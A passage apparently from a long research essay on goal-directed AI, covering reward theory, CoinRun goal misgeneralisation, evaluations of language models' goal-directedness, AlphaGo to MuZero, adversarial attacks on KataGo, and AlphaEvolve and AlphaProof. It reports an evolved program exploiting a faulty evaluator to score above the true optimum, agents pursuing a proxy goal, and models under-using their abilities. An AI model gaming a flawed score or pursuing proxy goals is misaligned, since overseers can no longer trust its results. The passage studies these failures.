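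Training plausibly favours planning where obstacles vary. A network that must cross millions of different mazes can't store a route for each, so training will favour one that works out its route from the maze in front of it. Where circumstances hardly vary, a fixed habit earns just as much reward, so training doesn't favour planning over it. Even in the mazes, training favours finding routes, and the resulting persistence need not extend to goals outside the kinds of task on which the system trained.

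Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained on reward need not want reward. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimiser that can have only one will take the reward and leave the pizza. Turner strongly disagreed that capable trained policies would be reward optimisers. In the gradient bandit rule, for example, the reward R appears in the update but not in the policy. Rewarding an agent for eating pizza makes it more likely to eat pizza, and the policy can acquire that tendency without containing any representation of the reward.

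In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from rewards and don't learn a model of the world to plan with. The gradient bandit is a simple example. A system that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the best one falls outside this limit, and it does plan for predicted reward. Even within the limit, a network could learn to represent its evaluator if doing so earned more reward. Turner's argument therefore shows that being trained on reward doesn't imply wanting reward, but it doesn't rule out that some trained systems will want it.

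It also matters whether learning has stopped. The essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure used to change the agent through feedback. After training ends, only the first kind of goal affects what the agent does. In people, and in the continually learning machines Sutton wants to build, both kinds operate at once, so reward can keep changing what the system pursues.

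### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested a real counterpart to the imagined red doors. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and everything else gives 0. They trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place.

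The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances but appears to pursue something other than the intended goal. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The coin may still have had some influence, because the agents missed it less often than a policy that ignored coins would have. However, *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, points out that skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain such a small advantage.

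Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agents were heading for the wall or simply to the right. They made the end wall permeable, and the agents went through it all 114 times they reached it. The training method, PPO, includes a critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward, and the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. An agent choosing moves to maximise that prediction would have stopped or come back. This fits Turner's argument well, and PPO is one of the methods his note covers. It is less clear that the agents were planning for anything. A policy that moves right and jumps over obstacles needs no representation of a goal, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisers.

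More varied training mostly removed the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could handle coins placed anywhere. The 2023 paper reports that an algorithm that kept learning on the test levels, without reward information, generalised correctly to the coin.

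It matters for premise 3 that the reward was correct. The system was rewarded only for getting the coin, unlike in reward hacking, where a system earns a high score but misses the goal. The failure came from keeping the policy and using it on levels where no evaluator was selecting its actions. A search that checks every output avoids this particular failure, because a proof that passes a sound checker is valid regardless of how the policy that wrote it would behave elsewhere. More varied training fixed the problem because the researchers knew that the coin's position mattered. On an open-ended problem, people may not know in advance which circumstances to vary.

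### Do language models pursue the goals they are given?

A language model receives its goal as text, and failing to reach it could be due to lack of ability or lack of application. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and score it as

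(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. Everitt and colleagues also tested each model on measuring alone. From its errors there, they simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured as carefully in the larger task. Suppose that random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17.4 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.8 cm. The model's score is its actual gain over random pairs divided by the simulated gain, which is 1.8 / 2.4, or 0.75.

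Most of the eight models tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, failed to use their full abilities on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still fell well short of using its full abilities.

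The score depends on assumptions about what a model could have done. Developers train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which may conflict with a request for precision, so a low score towards the stated goal could reflect another goal learned in training. The models date from April 2025 or earlier, and the team left out "thinking" models because they often made up the environment's responses. The results are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a model can have an ability without fully using it.

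In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, move through grids with walls to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance. When it needed a key to open a door, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. But when they removed the door and left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. Langosco and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in agents rewarded for opening chests with keys. Agents trained where keys were scarce collected far more than they could use when keys were plentiful. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the language model had learned from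 text about games to associate keys with progress.

To find out whether the model represented the grid and the goal, they trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction was blurred but usually placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were the best available on the reconstructed one, so many of the mistakes may have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate representation of the grid. However, about 87% of all moves were the best available on the real grid, slightly more than on the reconstruction, so the reconstruction is an imperfect guide to whatever the model was using.

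There were also signs of planning. A second probe, which read the model's activity before the model began to reason in text, predicted its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's moves by altering its internal activity, and succeeded only when they altered every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it output a move. They leave open whether the decoded map and plan cause the moves.

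## What game-playing programs show

The argument from measurable targets relies heavily on programs that play Go. DeepMind built AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero between 2015 and 2019. Each program after the first worked without something its predecessor had needed, so the series shows which parts of the method can be removed and which parts all four programs kept.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Checking every line of play would mean checking roughly 250^150, or 10^360, games, so McCarthy's method of trying everything in order cannot work in practice. The rules determine who has won a finished game, but they don't provide a way to score an unfinished one.

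### AlphaGo

AlphaGo used two neural networks to shrink the search. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the program can concentrate on the likely ones. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program doesn't have to follow every line of play to the end of the game.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team trained the policy and value networks. The policy network first learned by imitation, using 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. It was right 57% of the time on positions it hadn't seen. The team then trained a copy of it by RL, rewarding it for winning against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and the copy came to beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, the improved copy played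 itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different game. When the team had trained the value network on whole games instead, it had memorised the results and judged new positions poorly.

During a match, the program combined the two networks in a search. The search worked better with the policy that imitated people than with the stronger one trained by RL. Silver and his colleagues presume that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL optimizes for the single best one. If so, training can make a policy a better player but a worse source of varied moves for a search.

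AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by 5 games to 0, the first time a program had beaten a professional in the full game without a handicap. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1 in March 2016. In 2017 AlphaGo won 3 games to 0 against Ke Jie, the game's best player according to The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught*.

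### One step of the search

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. It does this by running many simulations, each of which has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each point until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds the new position to the tree, and the policy network gives each legal move there a probability.
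3. Evaluation: the value network estimates who will win. AlphaGo also played the game out to the end with a much faster and cruder policy, and averaged the two results.
4. Backup: the program updates the average value and the visit count of every move along the path.

The score in the selection step has two parts:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move a, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(a) is the probability the policy network gave the move, N(a) is its number of visits, N is the number of visits to all the moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second part is a bonus for moves that look plausible and have had few visits.

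Suppose there are two moves, c is 1, and the program has run 100 simulations. Move A has a probability of 0.8, 90 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 10 visits and an average value of 0.05. A's score is 0.10 + 0.8 × 10 / 91, or 0.19. B's is 0.05 + 0.2 × 10 / 11, or 0.23. The program therefore tries B, despite its lower probability and average value, because B has had fewer visits.

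If the program evaluates the new position at 0.60, B's average rises to 0.10, its score becomes 0.27, and the program tries B again. If it evaluates the position at −0.50, B's average falls to 0, its score drops to 0.17, and the program goes back to A. After the simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits, because one unusual evaluation affects a visit count less than it affects an average.

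### Search results as training targets

AlphaGo Zero learned without expert games, which can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) pointed out. It started from random play and used a single network to produce both the move probabilities and the value of the position.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a program that learns by playing against itself. Before each move, it runs a search of 1,600 simulations guided by a neural network. The search usually picks better moves than the network alone, so the program uses the results to train the network. It trains the network's move probabilities to match the share of search visits each move received, and its estimate of who will win to match the actual winner. A better network makes the next searches stronger, which gives the network better targets.

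Suppose that in the example, A has 400 visits and B has 1,200 after 1,600 simulations. The targets are then 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, whereas the network had given them 0.8 and 0.2. In a two-move policy like the one in the gradient bandit, each preference changes by the learning rate times the difference between the target and the current probability. With a learning rate of 1, A's preference falls by 0.55 and B's rises by 0.55, which cuts A's probability from 0.8 to 0.57. Imitation uses the same rule, but here the program's own search replaces the human expert. The evaluation that Sutton says imitation lacks has already happened, during the search and at the end of each game.

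Self-play also keeps the reward from staying at zero. One side wins even when both play badly, so the first random games already contain both successes and failures.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million training games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master's training had started with human games, and it had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

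Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program could beat it after less than a day of training. This is good evidence for Sutton's view that similarity to human examples is a poor measure of quality, at least in a game where a better measure is available.

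The search still mattered after training. The larger AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games. The network alone was nearly as strong as the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui (3,144), but if the scale holds over so wide a gap, it would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the same program with search.

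### Chess, shogi and Atari

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program without most of the Go-specific features of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero relied on Go positions being equivalent when rotated or reflected, which is not true of chess or its Japanese relative, shogi. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, and its settings were nearly identical for all three games. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish, a champion chess program, and eight to Elmo, a champion shogi program. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network was evidently very good at choosing which ones to examine.

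AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialised processors to generate its games. Generating them on one processor would have taken more than two years. The team also trained a separate network for each game, so the method is general but no single trained program is. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well.

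MuZero searched without using the game's rules. AlphaZero's search had used them to work out the position after each simulated move, list the legal moves there, and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero replaced all three uses with a network that learns to predict the reward, the value and the likely moves. The network's internal state doesn't have to resemble a board. MuZero still received the legal moves in the actual position, and its training games still followed the real rules and ended in real results.

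MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set new records for the average and median score on 57 Atari video games without being given their rules. Longer searches helped more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched for up to 100 times as long as it had in training, and it performed as well as a search that used the true rules. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed to a less accurate model. If they are right, searching longer helps much less when the model is less accurate.

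### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to play on the third line for territory and on the fourth for influence, and professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. The policy network had learned from human play, and according to DeepMind it put the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. A probability that low gives a move only a tiny bonus in the selection formula, so the search could visit move 37 most often, and choose it over moves the network rated as more likely, only if its simulations kept turning out well.

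Move 37 meets the definition of a goal-directed solution, because AlphaGo played it for its estimated contribution to winning. One victory is weak evidence that the move was good, since the winner of a game makes about a hundred others. People's use of AlphaGo's ideas is better evidence. AlphaGo often abandoned joseki, the standard exchanges in the corners, before professionals considered them finished. It also crawled along the second line, which is the route to defeat according to a proverb. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard joseki without training on human games, but later played new ones more often. Ke Jie studied AlphaGo's moves after losing to it, and The Economist reports that he then won 22 games in a row against human opponents. He was already the best player, so the streak proves little by itself, but it suggests that the moves work outside the program's search.

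### Animal insight

In *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), Marta Halina, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, asks whether any of this resembles creative problem-solving in animals. She applies the standards of comparative psychology, where a common definition of insight is "the sudden emergence of a complete solution without trial and error". The definition excludes trial and error because an animal can learn a successful action from its rewards without understanding why it works, as Thorndike's cats may have done. Experimenters test for understanding by giving an animal a problem it has never met and watching its first attempt.

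In the early twentieth century, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler tested chimpanzees by hanging bananas out of their reach. The apes would examine the scene and then seem to grasp the whole solution at once. In a later test, a raven finds food hanging from its perch on a string too long to raise in one pull. It has to pull up a length, hold it underfoot and reach down for more. One raven pecked at the string a few times, then carried out about 30 of these actions without an error until it had the food. The raven seems to have planned this in advance, but the sight of the food coming closer may instead have rewarded each pull and prompted the next.

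The case of Betty, a New Caledonian crow, shows how hard it is to rule out such explanations. When another crow flew off with the hooked wire she needed to lift a small bucket out of a tube, she bent a straight wire into a hook and used that. Researchers at Oxford thought she might understand how hooks work. But she sometimes bent a wire and then tried the unbent end, and later studies found that crows of her species make hooked tools in the wild.

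Halina takes two abilities from this literature: trying out actions mentally before taking them, and understanding things through properties that hold in any setting, such as rigidity or weight. In a classic experiment, people had to fix a candle to a wall with a box of tacks and some matches. Few thought of emptying the box and pinning it up as a shelf, because they saw it only as a container.

She concludes that AlphaGo has something like the first ability. Its tree search generates possible moves, follows their consequences and rejects bad ones before the program makes a move. This is trial and error, but it happens in simulation, and the psychologists' definition is meant to exclude trials in the world. AlphaGo's training weakens the comparison, however, because psychologists also exclude animals that have practised the task. AlphaGo evaluates simulated positions with a value network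 trained on millions of games, so even when a position is new to it, the kind of problem is familiar.

AlphaGo lacks the second ability. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who holds all four corners. A human player can adjust as soon as someone explains this, but AlphaGo cannot, because everything it has learned is based on the standard game. A programmer could write the corner bonus into the rules and train AlphaZero again, so this limits the trained program more than the method. But the programmer has to know the new rules, and on an open-ended problem there may be no one who does.

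Halina still credits AlphaGo with the most radical kind of creativity recognised by the philosopher Margaret Boden, which changes the space in which people think about a problem. Her case is good for human players. They had relied on proverbs and set sequences that also narrowed their view, and AlphaGo made them reconsider. But the program's own space of options did not change. From the first training game to the last, it chose among points on the board and was judged by the score at the end.

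### Losing to a bad player

KataGo, an open-source program trained by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it. These adversaries could query KataGo's network without limit, and they played against a version that did not learn from its defeats.

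An adversary trained to beat the Go program KataGo won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, at about the level of a top-100 European player. The adversary's training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. It claimed one corner and left scattered stones in the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed as if the game were over, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, the stones stayed and KataGo got no points for the territory around them.

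Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. This blocked the trick without making the program noticeably weaker, so they trained a second adversary against the protected version. This adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games when the protected KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of games against the ordinary KataGo with 10 million simulations per move.

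Wang and colleagues report that the underlying weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist such attacks. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs that the adversary had never played, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

The adversaries beat KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but the adversaries play Go badly and lose even to amateurs. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends with a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training rewarded it for beating versions of itself, and those versions rarely, if ever, built the positions that the adversaries build.

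The failure resembles the one in CoinRun, but it occurred even though KataGo, unlike the CoinRun agents, had a search that used the exact rules at every move. A search that stops before the end of the game depends on the network's estimates, which were badly wrong about these positions. Strong average play therefore did not guarantee that KataGo had mastered the stated goal, winning, in every position it could meet.

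The attack was also a success for trial-and-error learning, since the adversaries found a surprising solution to the problem they were set. Wang and colleagues started them against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo and moved them up as they began to win. Against KataGo at full strength, they would have lost almost every game at first and couldn't have learned much. The adversaries also learned to predict which side would own each point on the board at the end, so they could learn even from games they lost.

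### What a game supplies

Every program in the series, including MuZero, learned with four advantages that come with a game:

- *Exact rules.* The legal moves and their effects are known and never change. MuZero had to learn them for its search, but it learned them from games in which they always held.
- *A free and perfect simulator.* A practice game on a computer is a real game of Go, with nothing lost in translation. Trials cost only computing time, although a great deal of it. Played one after another at 200 moves each, the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's first run would have taken about 12 years.
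- *An undisputed score.* Everyone accepts the result, though for Go even this took some work. Under human scoring rules the result is not well defined if play stops before the boundaries are settled, so the AlphaGo Zero team trained the program with a stricter set made for computers.
- *Opponents that improve with the learner.* A program that plays itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, so it never wins or loses every game. Atari games don't supply this, but most of them award points along the way, which does a similar job.

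With these advantages, trial and error produced solutions that serve the goal, including some that surprised people who had studied Go all their lives. This strongly supports the argument in cases where the score covers everything anyone wants from the result. Even in those cases, it supports the claim that a system can find good solutions, while KataGo's defeats are evidence against the stronger claim that it will find one in every case.

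Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, suggested in 2017 that the approach behind AlphaGo could help with any problem that comes down to an intelligent search through an enormous number of possibilities, such as protein folding or finding promising drug molecules and chemical reactions. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, has since proposed extending the approach to rewards measured in the real world. Such problems can lack advantages that games usually provide. A simulated drug trial is reliable only if the simulator models the biology accurately, and MuZero's results on Atari suggest that more search does little to make up for a bad model. Some games lack these advantages too. The newer ARC-AGI-3, for example, doesn't state its goal. Formal mathematics has more of the advantages than medicine does, because a proof checker applies exact rules and its verdict is hard to dispute. But mathematics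 has no natural counterpart to an evenly matched opponent, since the difficulty of an open conjecture doesn't adjust to the program's skill.

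## Searching for mathematics and code with an automatic checker

Developers have two main ways to make up for the lack of an evenly matched opponent in mathematics. They can choose problems where a checker can measure partial progress, or train a program on a great many problems, including easy ones.

Packing problems suit the first approach. In Wei's example, the task is to fit 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible regular hexagon, and nobody knows how small that is. Area grows with the square of the side, so the outer side must be at least √11, or about 3.32. According to R&D World, the best arrangement before 2025 was found in 2015 by the geometer Maurizio Morandi, with an outer side of about 3.943. The small hexagons fill about 71% of the large one.

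Two coordinates and an angle give the position of each small hexagon, so an arrangement is a list of 33 numbers that a search can vary. A checker tests each of the 55 pairs of hexagons for a straight line, along an edge of one, that separates the two. If every pair passes, it calculates how large the outer hexagon has to be. An outer hexagon with side L has its edges L × √3/2 from its centre, so if the furthest any small hexagon reaches towards an edge is 3.5 from the centre, L is 3.5 × 2/√3, or 4.04. Smaller is better, so the score can be −L. A small move that reduces the furthest reach to 3.45 raises the score from −4.04 to −3.98. The score therefore shows when an attempt is getting closer, whereas testing Ashby's 1,000 switches only as a whole does not.

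### Evolving programs

A simple search for a good arrangement of hexagons would move one hexagon slightly at a time and keep the moves that help. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, instead uses a language model to vary a program that generates the mathematical object. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why this can work better. Many of the best mathematical objects are so regular that a few lines of code can generate them, whereas the many mediocre ones on which a simple search gets stuck may have no short description. A search through short programs therefore tends to avoid them. Each call to a language model takes far more computation than moving a hexagon, but the search may need thousands or millions of times fewer candidates.

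FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works on a larger scale. FunSearch changes a single function of 10 to 20 lines, uses millions of samples from a small language model and gains nothing from a bigger one. AlphaEvolve changes whole files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and improves with the model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop of five steps:

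1. A person supplies an evaluator, a working first program and, usually, a description of the problem.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program and some other good programs from its database, and puts them in a prompt along with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to particular lines of the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores the result.
5. The database stores the new program, and the loop returns to step 2.

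The database must hold varied programs, or the search will settle too early on one idea. AlphaEvolve combines two standard methods to maintain this variety. It keeps the best program of each of several kinds, and it lets separate populations evolve in parallel.

The first program might set the hexagons out in loose rows that need an outer side of 5. The language model might add a routine that pushes the outermost hexagons inwards, which brings the side down to 4.5, and a later change might let the hexagons turn. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, the evolved program itself searches for arrangements. The evaluator gives it the best arrangement so far and a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, and scores it on the best arrangement it reaches. A single call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. Programs that make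 large, rough improvements tend to score best early on, and those that make fine adjustments tend to score best later.

AlphaEvolve reduced the outer hexagon's side to 3.931, an improvement of 0.3%, but it has probably lost the record since. Wizwand's *Hexagon Packing on HEX n=11 (test)*, a benchmark-results page, lists a side of 3.9245 for ImprovEvolve in February 2026. The method is not unique to DeepMind. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an openly available system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. None of these results rules out a still smaller hexagon, because an arrangement proves only that the smallest possible side is no larger than the one it achieves.

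### AlphaEvolve's results

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the matched results are probably already the best possible, so 20% may be a large share of the problems that left room for improvement. However, the team selected the problems rather than sampling them at random. Most of the new results came on problems suggested by two mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to put the problems to the system. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) credits AlphaEvolve with having "advanced over 50 open mathematical problems", but that is the number it attempted.

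Most of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. It also worked on an inequality that holds for every non-negative function as long as a certain constant is small enough. Each function sets an upper limit on the constant, and AlphaEvolve found one that lowered the best known limit from 1.5098 to 1.5053. Finding better functions can't raise the best proven lower limit, which is 1.28.

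The result that attracted the most attention concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice reduces the 4 × 4 case to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. An earlier system had reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications also existed, but they don't work recursively. Most of the saving would come from recursion, which means treating a large matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and multiplying the blocks in the same way.

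The number of multiplications is a poor guide for a search, because a program may go from 49 to 48 without any sign that it is getting close. Novikov and colleagues therefore evolved a program that looks for methods from many random starting points. They scored it on both the lowest number it reached and the share of starts that reached it, so a program that gets to 49 from half its starts ranks above one that gets there from a tenth. The evaluator also rounded the numbers in each method to whole or half numbers and tested the rounded version, so that the result would be exact. The successful program resulted from 15 changes.

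Code may need to do more than pass its test. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and the evaluator scored it in a simulator that replayed past workloads. The team then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measured its effect again after Google began using it. On average, it recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which jobs would otherwise have left stranded. These later measurements played no part in selecting the rule, so they support premise 3 in this case. AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of code for running language models by 32%. The evaluator had compared each version with the original on random inputs, which can miss a rare error, so experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

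### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including Tao and Gómez-Serrano, later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported its failures as well as its successes. Some of the problems already had solutions, so the researchers could see how close AlphaEvolve came. It matched the best known results on most of the problems, beat them on several and fell short on others. One task was to place points on a sphere so that the solid with those corners has the largest volume. There it matched about 60 known results to 13 digits and improved none of them.

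Human advice made a large difference. One problem asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every d, the running total of the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −2 and 2. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. Without help, AlphaEvolve reached 200 before progress slowed. It reached 380 in the same time when the team suggested sequences in which the term at position m × n is the product of the terms at m and n, or nearly so. On another problem, it found much better constructions after the team told it only how good a construction was possible, though nobody could truthfully give that hint about a record that hasn't yet been beaten. Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

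Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues may have needed less time because they took their problems from the mathematical literature, where other people had already stated them precisely.

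Even so, they got one of the scores wrong. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some pairs, and the task was to find the lowest possible density of triangles for every density of edges. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs, and each gave a point on a chart of triangle density against edge density. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise. But the true boundary bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it, through combinations of densities that no graph has. AlphaEvolve placed its points to take advantage of this, and scored better than the true optimum.

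The team noticed the fault in the evaluator because the mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved the optimum. They replaced the straight lines with bounds that can't cut below the boundary, and the search then converged on the right curve. A faulty evaluator is harder to notice on a problem without a known optimum, because a real success would also produce a score better than any before.

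A correct score can also mislead if the question is about infinitely many cases and the evaluator tests only some. One problem concerned how certain sets behave as they grow without limit. For prime numbers around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better than the best known growth rate. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the sets and would disappear in larger ones. A claim about all prime numbers needs a proof, and Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) warn in *EPOCH* that people too easily conflate better benchmark scores, checks of finite objects and theorems. The hexagons avoid this difficulty because the claim concerns a single arrangement, which the checker can examine completely.

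### A proof checker as the reward

Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes two ways to verify an AI system's mathematical discovery. A computer can confirm a proof, or an expert can certify the result. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, makes confirmation by computer possible.

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They start with a = r + r and b = s + s, and must name a number t such that a + b = t + t. If they name r + s, the equation left to prove is (r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s), which a standard algebra command can prove. Lean also allows them to name r, but that leaves (r + r) + (s + s) = r + r, which is false unless s is zero. After each step Lean lists what remains to be proved, but it does not indicate whether a remaining statement can be proved. It accepts the proof when nothing remains.

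Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature*, treats proving a theorem much as AlphaZero treats a board game. The list of statements left to prove is the position, a proof step is a move and a finished proof is a win. A neural network suggests steps and estimates how promising each position is, a tree search explores them, and reinforcement learning trains the network on the outcomes. An automatic checker marks the proofs, so no person has to, and a false proof earns no reward, however convincing it looks.

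The team had a language model translate ordinary mathematical problems into millions of Lean statements of varying difficulty, so that some would be within AlphaProof's reach. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practise by proving or disproving the resulting statements. To solve the hardest problems, it trained on many variants of each one, some of them easier. These variants helped keep the difficulty near AlphaProof's level, as an evenly matched opponent does in Go.

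At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and together with the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 it reached the silver-medal standard. People translated those problems into Lean by hand, and this time the translation had to be right. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, since these don't include −1. Someone who forgets this may state a different theorem from the one they intended, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it. According to Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, passing such a check shows that the candidate meets the stated constraints, but is not yet an explanation or a finding about the wider world.

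Georgiev and colleagues combined the two kinds of checker. They asked AlphaEvolve for small sets of points, in finite grids, that contain a line in every direction. It had to write one program that worked for grids of many prime side lengths, and the evaluator scored the program by the average size of its sets. In three dimensions, it found a construction slightly smaller than the best known. Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, derived a formula for the construction's size and a proof, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and AlphaProof could not formalize it at the time, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

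### Training on one problem, or planning the search

AlphaEvolve's language model stays the same throughout a run, and only the database improves. TTT-Discover, a 2026 system by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, also trains the model with RL on the single problem it is trying to solve. Xin, Siow and colleagues explain in *EurekAgent* (2026) that the reward is the problem's score.

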